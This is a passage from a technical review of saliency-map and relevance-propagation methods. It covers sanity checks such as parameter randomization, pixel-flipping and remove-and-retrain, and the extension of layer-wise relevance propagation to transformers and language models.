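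Subtraction may also fail to make the map specific to a class. In the small network, with each pass starting at 1, the positive-only map is (1, 0) for both classes. Reversing the output weights gives (⅔, ⅓) for both. Contrastive excitation backpropagation therefore gives (⅓, 0) for both class A and class B.

Sixt and colleagues conclude that both contrastive methods increase class sensitivity without solving the underlying problem. The subtraction introduces negative entries only at the top of the network, and the layers below still multiply by non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues expect the maps to become insensitive to the class again in a network with more fully connected layers.

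*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes a further drawback. The penalties from two other classes can cancel the relevance of the unit that matters, so the map marks the wrong input. The paper proposes a different starting signal, based on the gradient of the softmax function. But according to *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023), both this method and contrastive LRP remove too many pixels, sometimes including the entire object. Both methods change only the relevance at the output layer. When a pixel is real evidence for two classes, subtraction can erase it from both maps.

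### Competition for pixels

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute a map for every class and compare the maps pixel by pixel, without subtracting them. In the chosen class's map, they keep a positive pixel only if its value is the highest across all classes, and a negative pixel only if its value is the lowest. They apply this to gradient times input and to LRP.

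With random weights, each of k classes is equally likely to win a pixel, so about 1/k of the pixels remain and the map is almost blank. Gupta and Arora argue that many more pixels remain in a trained network, because the gradient of the predicted class is more strongly correlated with the input. Their method passes the randomization test, but partly because competition between classes removes most pixels when the classes' gradients are unrelated.

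Competition cannot fix a map that has fully converged. Each class's map under the positive-only rule is then the same pattern multiplied by that class's logit. The predicted class has the highest logit, so if that logit is positive, it wins every pixel and its map is unchanged. Every other class with a positive logit gets a blank map. The competition therefore only identifies the predicted class, which was already known, and adds no information about where the evidence lies.

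### Replies from LRP's authors

Several of LRP's inventors responded in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which argues that the randomization test alone is a poor reason to discard a method. Even if that is right, it applies to only part of the evidence against these rules, because the random-logit test, the cosine measure and the comparison between the cat and the spaniel all keep the trained weights.

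A second reply disputes the finding itself. According to Sixt and Landgraf, Arras and others claimed in 2022 that deep Taylor decomposition does not have these problems. Sixt and Landgraf tried to reproduce that work and took the attempt as a further sign that the quality of explanations is hard to judge by experiment.

In 2025, Binder and colleagues gave a more favourable explanation for LRP's low sensitivity to random weights, attributing it to bounds on relevance values that do not depend on the weights. These bounds cannot explain why the pattern of values stays the same, especially after normalization has removed differences in size. For the positive-only rule, their analysis involves the same non-negative matrices whose products tend towards rank 1. The two accounts are compatible because the same rule can keep relevance values small and lose information about the class. The low sensitivity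 that Binder and colleagues call robustness is useful when changes in the weights should not affect the explanation, but the explanation should still depend on whether the class being explained is a cat or a spaniel.

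## Disputes over the randomization test, and tests that delete pixels

Since 2018, researchers have used the parameter randomization test to rule out some methods and rank the rest. Its critics agree that a map should change when the network does, but they dispute whether an unchanged map always means that the method has failed, and whether a changed map is evidence for the method. Other tests keep the trained weights and delete pixels from the image, and they often rank the same methods differently.

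### How the choice of task affects the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, start with the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. The map for a random network may highlight it too, since even random filters can respond to strokes. The two maps then look alike even if the method works properly. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of this problem, because most show one object near the centre.

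They describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images people use to compare the maps. Their remedy is to average over several tasks. Let S(x; M_t) be the map of image x for a network trained on task t, and S(x; M′) the map for a random network. The effect of training on the map is then

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x),

where P(t | x) is the probability that image x came from task t. The original test uses only ordinary tasks. Yona and Greenfeld add artificial ones in which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than a random one:

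- In the first task, half of the digits lose their bottom half, and the network has to tell cut digits from intact ones. If this task and ordinary digit recognition are equally likely beforehand, an intact digit is twice as likely to come from the ordinary task, so the weights are ⅔ and ⅓. For guided backpropagation, the difference is roughly zero on the ordinary task but clearly not on the new one, so the average is not zero either.
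- In the second, some digits share the image with a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learns to identify the digit and another the added shape, each with 99% accuracy.
- In the third, each image joins two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, from two groups of five classes. The correct label is always the class from the first group. A pretrained ResNet18, fine-tuned on these pairs, reached an accuracy of about 77%.

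In the espresso example, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when applied to the fine-tuned network. When applied to a random network, or to the pretrained network before fine-tuning, both produced maps that covered both photographs. Both methods therefore pass the test, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that it gives no reason to prefer plain gradients.

The argument weakens conclusions drawn from MNIST, where a correct map and an uninformative one can look the same. It is a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, whose maps depend on the early layers but not on the last one. The experiments cannot reveal this flaw because they compare a trained network with a completely random one. A defender of the original test can also reply that passing on an artificial task does not make up for failing on the photographs people want explained. Yona and Greenfeld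 themselves say that their modified test may be too weak to separate methods.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues measured another source of similarity, the final multiplication by the input, in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021). They computed integrated gradients with and without the factor x − x̄, the difference between image and baseline, while randomizing an Inception network from the top down. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onward, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original was about half what it was with the factor. DeepLIFT without the factor also responded to random weights.

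In a classifier of positive and negative sentences, by contrast, both versions of integrated gradients changed as soon as randomization began. Each word enters this network as a long list of numbers, and the program adds up the attribution values for those numbers to get one score per word, so positive and negative values largely cancel. The same formula can therefore pass the randomization test on text and fail it on photographs. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at maps with and without the factor, but the version without it no longer shows contributions, because its values do not add up to the change in the output.

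### What a random network keeps

The *Shortcomings* paper by Binder, Weber and colleagues raises two further objections. One is that the test gives good scores to noise. A program that returned new random pixels each time would pass perfectly, because its maps before and after randomization would be unrelated.

Randomizing the upper layers also leaves the activity of the lower layers intact. Suppose one hidden unit outputs 10 and another outputs 1, and we replace the trained output weights with ones drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The first unit still makes the larger contribution, in absolute value, about 94% of the time, so a correct map of contributions should still somewhat resemble the original. Binder and Weber's team conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods.

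A recent comparison makes it possible to weigh both objections. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) computed maps for 565 photographs before and after randomizing every convolutional and fully connected layer. The rank correlations between the absolute values of the two maps were:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.233 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 |
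| DeepLIFT | 0.216 | 0.224 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.020 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.341 | 0.250 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| LRP, α = 2 and β = 1 | 0.299 | 0.217 |

After randomization, SmoothGrad's maps stay more similar to the originals than the plain gradient's do in both networks, as expected if noise helps a method pass. But Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and have the similarity values closest to zero, so a method does not need noise to pass. The result also depends on the similarity measure. LIME and KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, give one value to each of about 80 regions of the image. On VGG-16, KernelSHAP's rank correlation after randomization was only 0.075, but a measure that compares the directions of edges gave 0.868. The edges come from the program that divides the image into regions, and that program does not use the network.

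*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two variants of the model parameter randomization test (MPRT) meant to improve it. Smooth MPRT averages each map over noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, which reduces the effect of noise in them. Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network and checks whether the map becomes more complex, rather than measuring similarity between maps. It assumes that a trained network produces a more orderly map than a random one. The paper reports that both variants are more reliable than the original. Efficient MPRT's assumption is questionable, though, because guided backpropagation redraws more of the background when the weights are random. Its map could therefore become more complex without ever depending on the class.

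In 2019, Gupta and Arora asked for subtler tests, because randomizing a layer or all the labels changes the network drastically. A method can easily pass such a drastic test. For example, their own method, competition between classes, blanks most of the map once the weights are random.

*Playing the Network Backward* also examines where the dependence on the weights gets lost. It describes the backward pass as a collection of random routes from the logit to the pixels, and the map shows only where those routes end. It then measures the distance between two networks' routes, which is 0 if the routes have the same probabilities in both networks and 1 if the networks share no routes. This distance rose sharply with the first randomized layer, and across photographs it was almost unrelated to how similar the maps were.

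A method can use the learned weights at every step and still fail the test. Suppose that a trained network sends all its relevance through one hidden unit and a random network sends it all through another, and that both units divide it equally between the same two pixels. The maps are then identical, even though the relevance took entirely different routes. This does not justify relying on the map, which is all the user sees, as the paper itself says.

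### Pixel-flipping

A deletion test starts from the idea that the score should fall quickly if one removes the pixels that a map ranks highest. Samek and colleagues turned this into a general procedure, now known as pixel-flipping:

1. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by their values in the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked square with random colours and record the score of the predicted class.
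3. Do the same with the next square, and continue for 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image.

If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is the number of replacements, the result for one image is the average fall in the score,

(1/(L + 1)) Σ_k [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L.

If the score falls from 10 to 7, 4 and 3, the result is (0 + 3 + 6 + 7)/4 = 4. If it falls from 10 to 9, 8 and 7 in a random order, the result is 1.5.

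Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections and repeated every run ten times with new random colours. LRP had the best results on all three, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. The deconvnet was second and gradients were last. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, gradients did worse than a random order.

Their explanation for SUN397 is that the classifier was trained on a different collection of scenes, so its gradients there describe a region of image space outside its training data. On test photographs from the collection it was trained on, the gradient order did better than the random order at first. They also point out that a gradient identifies one specific change that would lower the score, whereas this test makes arbitrary changes.

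The deconvnet succeeds on the test even though its maps hardly change with the class. The test cannot detect this fault because it uses only maps for the predicted class.

As a secondary criterion, Samek and colleagues measured how well the maps compress, reasoning that a good map contains little besides the relevant regions. For ImageNet, the average file sizes were 154 KB for LRP, 164 KB for the deconvnet and 177 KB for the gradient. The noise in a grainy gradient map worsens its score on this criterion but improves its score on the randomization test.

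The choice of replacement also affects the result. In the small network, class A has a score of 1 at the input (2, 1). Setting the first pixel to 0 leaves the score at 1, because the third hidden unit switches on and offsets the loss. Setting the same pixel to 1 lowers the score to −2. Samek and colleagues chose random colours to avoid favouring any particular replacement, but a photograph with squares of coloured noise is unlike anything in the training data. When the score falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the noise itself.

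### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these two causes in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image and trains a new network on what is left. Because the new network was trained on images with deleted pixels, if its accuracy is low, those pixels must have contained information that the remaining ones lack.

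According to Elangovan and Ting's summary of the results, many popular methods ranked pixels no better than chance, and the methods' relative performance varied with the data set. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were among those that failed. SmoothGrad's squared variant and VarGrad clearly beat a random ranking, but ordinary SmoothGrad did not.

ROAR did not include LRP, so it does not directly contradict the ranking of Samek and colleagues. But its results conflict with the impression that most maps at least beat a random order, and retraining could be expected to produce this conflict for two reasons.

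First, redundant features can make pixel-flipping and ROAR disagree about the same map. Suppose each photograph of a shop shows the same sign on the left and on the right, and a network has learned to use only the left one. A correct map highlights the left sign. When pixel-flipping removes that sign, the network's score collapses. In ROAR, a new network trained on the altered photographs learns to use the right sign and is as accurate as before, so the correct map seems worthless.

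The second is that the shape of the deleted region can carry information. If a map marks the strokes of a 7 perfectly and the test paints them grey, the result is a grey 7, which a new network can easily learn to read. Random deletion leaves no such shape, so it may score better than a method that traces outlines precisely.

ROAR thus measures how much information about the class disappears from the data, while pixel-flipping measures how a particular trained network responds to the deletions. Pixel-flipping is therefore closer to what is needed to explain that network, but it relies on unnatural images. ROAR avoids those images but tests a different network. VarGrad does well on ROAR even though it is zero for every linear model, which is another reason not to treat ROAR as a test of contributions.

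### Newer benchmarks and the question of stability

Adding more tests has not produced an agreed ranking of methods. Elangovan and Ting cite LATEC, a 2024 benchmark that combined 17 methods with 20 measures in 7,560 configurations and found that conflicting measures make rankings unreliable.

One response is to search for important regions directly. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that divide a photograph into 64 regions, start from an empty image and repeatedly add the region that raises the score most. Ranking all 64 regions takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 forward passes, whereas a gradient needs a single backward pass. According to Gu and colleagues, such searches now lead on insertion and deletion tests, which track the score as regions are added or removed.

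That lead comes partly from the search maximizing the same kind of score that the insertion test measures. The result still directly shows which regions preserve the score, but adding one region at a time can miss combinations. For min(x₁, x₂), adding either input alone leaves the output at 0, so the first step has no basis for choosing either one. Gu and colleagues therefore also search for sets of regions of a fixed size.

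Researchers have also tested whether saliency maps stay stable when a model is fine-tuned. Elangovan and Ting compared chest X-ray classifiers before and after fine-tuning, using only the 2,430 of 3,354 images that every network classified correctly at both stages, so that corrected mistakes could not explain any difference. For InceptionV3, the choice of method mattered most on COVID-19 images, where the overlap between the two stages was 0.720 with LayerCAM but only 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting argue that a claim of stability is meaningless unless it names the saliency method, and that regulators should require the method to be named.

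The recommendation is sensible, but it leaves open how much overlap is desirable. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and here it also improved the classifiers, so a map that depends on the weights should change too. A method that ignored the network completely would have a perfect overlap of 1, but it would fail the randomization test because its maps would stay the same when the weights changed.

Stability under small changes to the image is no better as evidence of learning, because a network with random weights can produce maps almost as stable as those of a trained one. Kokhlikyan and colleagues added slight noise to ten photographs and measured how much the maps changed. For integrated gradients without the final factor, the average change was 0.26 in the trained Inception network and 0.30 after all its layers were given random weights.

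### What complete and additive maps cannot guarantee

One could require methods to satisfy reasonable mathematical properties instead of testing them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that completeness is not enough, even together with linearity (also called additivity), where the map of a sum of functions is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both completeness and linearity.

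The basic difficulty already appears with a single input. Take a baseline of 0, an input of x = 2 and three functions that all go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input:

| Function | Contribution of x | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | ½ |
| min(x, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 1 | −1 |

Completeness requires the contribution to equal the change in output, which is 1 in every row. This value does not show whether a slightly larger x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The same problem arises with many inputs if the method is additive and assigns zero contribution to inputs a function does not use, because one can add up such functions, one per input.

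Bilodeau, Jaques and their colleagues prove that for any reasonably flexible class of models, including neural networks, a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at such questions about the model's behaviour. The same holds for identifying spurious features (inputs the model should not rely on) and for advising someone which input to change to get a different decision.

The theorem proves that these methods can fail, not that they usually do. A trained classifier may behave much more regularly than the functions in the proof. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. In the table, they would correctly show the effect of small changes, but not how the output differs from its value at the baseline. The paper recommends stating the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, someone who wants to know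 whether a slightly brighter region would raise the score can brighten it and check the new score.

### Which property each test detects

Each test looks for one kind of failure and can miss others:

| Test | Failure it detects | What can pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The map ignores what the network learned | Pure noise |
| Another class, same weights | The map ignores the class | Pure noise |
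| Pixel-flipping | The marked pixels hardly affect this network | The same map for every class |
| Removal and retraining | Other pixels contain the same information | A map of pixels that the original network ignores |
| Overlap with the object | The map highlights the background | An outline of the main object |
| Small input noise | The map is unstable | A constant map |

*Playing the Network Backward* applied four of these tests to the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Besides established methods, it includes AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, and a sharpened alpha-beta rule of its own. The sharpened rule raises contributions to a power before dividing relevance. If two contributions are 3 and 1, the ordinary rule divides relevance 75 to 25, while squaring them first makes it 90 to 10. Here are the results, with settings for the adjustable methods chosen to favour overlap with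 the object:

| Method | Share inside the object (higher is better) | Pixel-flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | Change under small noise (lower is better) | Similarity after randomization (near 0 is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 | −0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 | 0.010 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.458 | 7.93 | 1.090 | 0.272 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 | 0.027 |
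| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 | 0.124 |
| LRP, α = 2 and β = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 | 0.454 |
| Sharpened alpha-beta rule | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 | 0.450 |

The gradient and the ordinary alpha-beta rule have nearly opposite results. The gradient's maps are the least similar to the originals after the weights are randomized, but it has the worst result in every other column. The alpha-beta rule is the most stable under noise and beats the gradient at pixel-flipping, yet its maps stay the most similar after randomization. A likely reason is that the gradient's fine detail depends on the exact weights and pixels, so it changes when either does. The alpha-beta rule mixes many contributions at every layer, which averages out noise along with much of what the upper layers have learned.

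A designer can trade one property of the sharpened rule for another. The rule has the highest share inside the object, but it does worse than the ordinary rule at pixel-flipping and is more than four times as sensitive to noise. Choosing its settings for pixel-flipping instead improves its score on that test from 7.48 to 6.78 but lowers the share inside the object from 0.711 to 0.549.

The gamma rule avoids such conflicts and does fairly well in all four columns, although its similarity after randomization is 0.234 on the measure that compares edges. But none of the four columns would show whether a method draws the same map for every class. Testing for that requires comparing maps of two different classes for the same photograph, using the trained weights.

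## Transformers and language models, 2021 to 2026

Researchers designed most of the older rules for networks that alternate weighted sums with ReLU. Transformers, which underlie current language models and many image models, also multiply and divide computed quantities by each other. At these steps, gradient times input no longer adds up to the output, and the original relevance rules don't specify how to split the relevance. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several ways to handle these steps.

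### What a transformer adds

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words in a text and patches in an image. Each token enters as a list of numbers, its embedding. In an attention layer, learned weights turn each token into a query, a key and a value. If the matrices Q, K and V collect these for all tokens, the layer computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) and O = AV,

where d is the length of a key. The entry A_ji is an attention weight. It determines how much of token i's value goes into the output for token j. The weights of a convolutional filter stay fixed after training, but attention weights depend on the input, so AV multiplies two computed quantities, and so does QKᵀ.

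Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a list of numbers from each number, then divides by their standard deviation. The small fully connected networks between attention layers often use GELU instead of ReLU. GELU(z) is z · Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. GELU is smooth and slightly negative for negative inputs.

Most of the older methods rely on something that these parts change:

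| Method | What it relies on | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output | Products and normalization do not scale this way |
| Deconvnet, guided backpropagation | Every unit is either active or silent | GELU has no on-off mask |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Fixed weights connect the units | Attention weights depend on the input |
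| Grad-CAM | A late convolutional layer | Most transformers have none |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Each nonlinear function has one input | Products and softmax have several |
| Plain gradients, SmoothGrad | The network has a gradient | Nothing |

### Attention maps and relevance

Attention weights are an incomplete explanation of a transformer's output because they describe only one step of one layer, and a map of them is the same for every class. Attention rollout, from 2020, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace tokens back to the input, but it still ignores the values and the fully connected networks.

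*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) first applied relevance propagation to transformers, using it to score attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer. The backward pass stopped at the layer of interest, so it produced no map of the input.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf combined the two approaches in 2021. Their method propagates relevance from the output, multiplies it by the gradient in each attention layer, averages the result over the heads, and combines the layers as rollout does. The gradient makes the map depend on the class. The method covers only self-attention, where all tokens come from one sequence. Their follow-up, *Generic Attention Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi Modal and Encoder Decoder Transformers* (2021), extends it to attention between two sequences, such as a text and an image.

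Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) report in *AttnLRP* that the follow-up dropped relevance and used only attention and gradients, which improved faithfulness in those layers. They object that both versions keep only positive evidence and cannot assign importance to units elsewhere in the network.

### Products and normalization

The smallest example of the difficulty is a single product, y = a · b, with a = 2 and b = 3:

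| Rule | a | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| a counts as a fixed weight | 0 | 6 | 6 |

For a product of two factors, gradient times input attributes the whole output to each factor, because the output would drop to 0 if either were removed. The attributions then sum to twice the output. Assigning half the output to each factor corrects the sum and agrees with Shapley values and integrated gradients for a baseline of zero.

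Normalization has the opposite effect. For example, it turns the inputs (1, 1, 3, 3), which have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, into (−1, −1, 1, 1). Doubling all four inputs leaves the outputs unchanged, so gradient times input sums to zero for each output. For the fourth output, which is 1, it gives (0, 0, −1.5, 1.5).

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that in general the total relevance shrinks by a factor of ε/(ε + variance), where ε is a tiny constant that programs add to prevent division by zero. If ε is one millionth and the variance is 1, almost all the relevance disappears. They also prove that attention breaks conservation whenever the tokens' embeddings are correlated with the logits that determine their attention weights. Such a correlation is likely, since the logits are computed from the embeddings. In one of their transformers, trained on digits,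 the sum of gradient times input was almost anticorrelated with the output.

Their remedy is to treat both the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Each layer then becomes a weighted sum, so the basic relevance rule applies. In the normalization example, the fourth output gives (−0.25, −0.25, −0.75, 2.25), which sums to 1, as it should. Implementing this only requires marking these quantities as constants and running ordinary gradient times input.

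Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately on film reviews. In the first test, they started from a blank text, added words from most to least relevant, and recorded the probability of the correct class (higher is better). In the second, they removed words from least to most relevant and measured the squared change in the logits (lower is better).

| Method | Adding, SST-2 | Adding, IMDB | Removing, SST-2 | Removing, IMDB |
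|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 3.97 | 2.16 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 2.43 | 1.04 |
| Chefer and colleagues' follow-up | 0.821 | 0.872 | 2.26 | 1.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| Constant standard deviation | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

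Using both changes gave the best result on all nine data sets. Most of the improvement came from the change to normalization. On IMDB, holding only the attention weights constant did slightly worse than gradient times input in the first test.

Ali and colleagues then applied the method to a public sentiment classifier, explaining the difference between its positive and negative logits. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. "Lee", "Barry" and "Coen" pushed the classification most strongly towards positive, while "Saddam Hussein", "Castro" and "Chan" were among the names that pushed it most strongly towards negative.

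When attention weights are treated as constants, queries and keys receive no relevance, as the third row of the product table shows. A word that matters only because it directs attention to another word therefore receives no relevance for doing so.

### AttnLRP

AttnLRP sends relevance through the attention weights as well. It divides the relevance of a product equally among its factors. For the output O = AV, this gives each attention weight

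R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip / (2 O_jp) · R(O_jp),

plus a small ε in the denominator. The values receive the other half by the same formula, summed over j instead of p.

The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. Even when all its inputs are zero, softmax outputs equal positive weights, so Achtibat and colleagues argue that part of the relevance belongs to a hidden bias. If s_i is the softmax output for logit x_i, their rule is

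R(x_i) = x_i · (R(s_i) − s_i Σ_j R(s_j)).

Suppose the logits are 1 and 0, so the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If these weights have relevances of 3 and 0, the first logit receives a relevance of 0.81, the second receives 0, and the hidden bias absorbs the other 2.19.

This rule inherits a weakness of gradient times input, in that it can produce different maps for two transformers that compute the same function. Adding 10 to both logits leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the relevances to 8.88 and −8.07. A bias vector added to every key causes this kind of change because it shifts all the logits for a given query by the same amount.

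Achtibat and colleagues pass relevance through the division in normalization unchanged, as Ali and colleagues in effect do, and apply the same identity rule to GELU. At z = −1, GELU outputs −0.16. The identity rule assigns that value to the input, while gradient times input assigns it 0.08, which has the wrong sign. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early transformer implementations lacked a relevance rule for this step. Binder and colleagues report that the identity rule also works for GELU in practice, though they give no proof.

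With these rules, computing the whole map takes one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the map as the input times a gradient computed with modified local rules.

Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing tokens in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and computing the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area indicates greater faithfulness, and a random order scores about zero.

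| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2 7B, IMDB | LLaMA 2 7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Constant attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Constant attention weights, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

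AttnLRP came first in every column. In the vision transformer, nearly all of its lead came from the gamma rule, which Achtibat and colleagues used because the gradients were visibly noisy. Adding the same rule to the method with constant attention weights raised that method's score from 2.53 to 6.06. They didn't use the gamma rule in the language model, so the gain there came from AttnLRP's new treatment of the nonlinear parts.

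SmoothGrad did no better than chance on ImageNet, but *Playing the Network Backward* found that it beat the plain gradient at pixel-flipping on the same kind of vision transformer. SmoothGrad's performance therefore seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

Achtibat and colleagues also checked whether the most relevant token lay in the passage containing the answer to a question. In Mixtral 8x7b, a language model that routes each token to a few of its subnetworks, it did in 96% of cases with AttnLRP and 50% when attention weights were treated as constants. In Flan-T5-XL, which has no such routing, the figures were 94% and 91%. The test assumes that a model finds the answer only in that passage, which Achtibat and colleagues concede is not entirely accurate.

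### Does it match removing a word?

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that when relevance is split equally at each multiplication, the result depends on the order of multiplication. Take an output of 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the factor 4 receives half the relevance, and the split is (6, 6, 12). If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the split is (12, 6, 6). Splitting the relevance among all three factors at once would give each 8. AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance, as DeepLIFT does.

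You and colleagues then built two simplified attention networks with the same weights. One computed (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV), which are equal without a softmax in between, so the networks computed the same function. Both classified small digit images with 85% accuracy. The correlation between the two networks' maps was 0.79 for AttnLRP and 1 for integrated gradients.

Leave-one-out scores record how much a logit changes when one word is hidden. In BERT, a 12-layer language model, AttnLRP maps had an average correlation of 0.22 with these scores on SST, a collection of film-review sentences. With constant attention weights, the correlation was 0.52. On longer reviews from IMDB, the two correlations were 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both datasets.

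You et al. attribute much of the error to the softmax rule. When several logits are large but similar, the softmax's slope is a poor guide to what would happen if one of the words were removed. On SST, switching to constant attention weights helped most in the middle and late layers.

However, leave-one-out is a questionable standard. If a review praises a film in five places, hiding any one of them barely changes the score. You and colleagues also ran a deletion test, in which a larger difference between the two removal orders is better. On IMDB, leave-one-out scored 3.14, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for the method with constant attention weights. On SST, AttnLRP had the highest score (0.83), although it correlated less with leave-one-out than the other method did. A user who wants to know the effect of removing one word can remove it and see. The deletion results are more informative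 about groups of words, and they do not consistently favour either method.

### Relevance for positions

Attention treats tokens as an unordered set, so a transformer needs a separate signal for their order. Some models add a position vector to each token's embedding at the input. Others, including the LLaMA models, rotate every query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier methods lose the relevance that belongs to the position signal. Where a model adds a position vector to the embedding, they divide the relevance of the sum between the two in proportion to their values. If one entry of the embedding is 3, the position adds 1 and the sum has a relevance of 8, the embedding receives 6 and the position 2. A map that shows only the embedding's share leaves out the position's 2. Where a model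 encodes position by rotating queries and keys, they assign the position half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key, then add up the positive values over all layers.

They compared the result with AttnLRP, using the same two word tests as Ali and colleagues:

| Model and test | AttnLRP | Position only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, adding words (higher is better) | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
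| LLaMA 2 7B, removing words (lower is better) | 6.548 | 6.823 | 6.325 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, adding words (higher is better) | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, removing words (lower is better) | 68.856 | 63.141 | 63.424 |

The LLaMA 2 model classified film reviews, and the LLaMA 3 model answered multiple-choice questions. Bakish and colleagues claim better scores than AttnLRP on all measures for the film-review models, but on TinyLLaMA their method's error in the removal test was slightly higher than AttnLRP's, at 4.082 compared with 4.030. The vision results were also mixed. For the smallest of three image transformers, the relevance map's overlap with the object rose from 52.85% to 55.92%, but the model's accuracy fell less than with AttnLRP when they removed the most relevant patches first.

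Surprisingly, the relevance assigned to position alone does about as well as AttnLRP. One reason may be that, in models with rotary position embeddings, this relevance comes from the queries and keys, which also contain the token's content. A high value may therefore mean that attention to the token mattered, whatever its position.

The gain also depends on how the method adds up the layers. Without separate positive totals for each layer, the score for adding words on LLaMA 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's score. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for including this relevance in the map than for interpreting it as representing position.

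### Internal activations

The same backward pass assigns relevance to every unit inside the model. Achtibat and colleagues used this on Phi-1.5, a small language model, which continued "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant units, in layer 17, also responded strongly to texts about cold weather. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a unit associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store instead. This confirms that the units can steer the output, but it is weaker evidence for the relevance ranking, because amplifying the sweets unit could have this effect even if the cold-weather unit had played no part in predicting "Arctic". One suggested use of LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, is to label units using these relevance values.

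A more direct way to test an internal activation is to swap it, a procedure called activation patching. One runs the model on two prompts, for instance about a polar bear and a camel, replaces one activation in the first run with its value from the second, and records the change in the output. Each activation needs its own forward pass. Attribution patching estimates all the changes from a single backward pass. If a is the activation and a′ its replacement, the estimate is

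(a′ − a) · ∂S/∂a.

Jafari and colleagues proposed relevance patching (RelP) in 2025. It replaces the derivative with the coefficient from a relevance rule. For a nonzero activation, this coefficient is the activation's relevance divided by its value.

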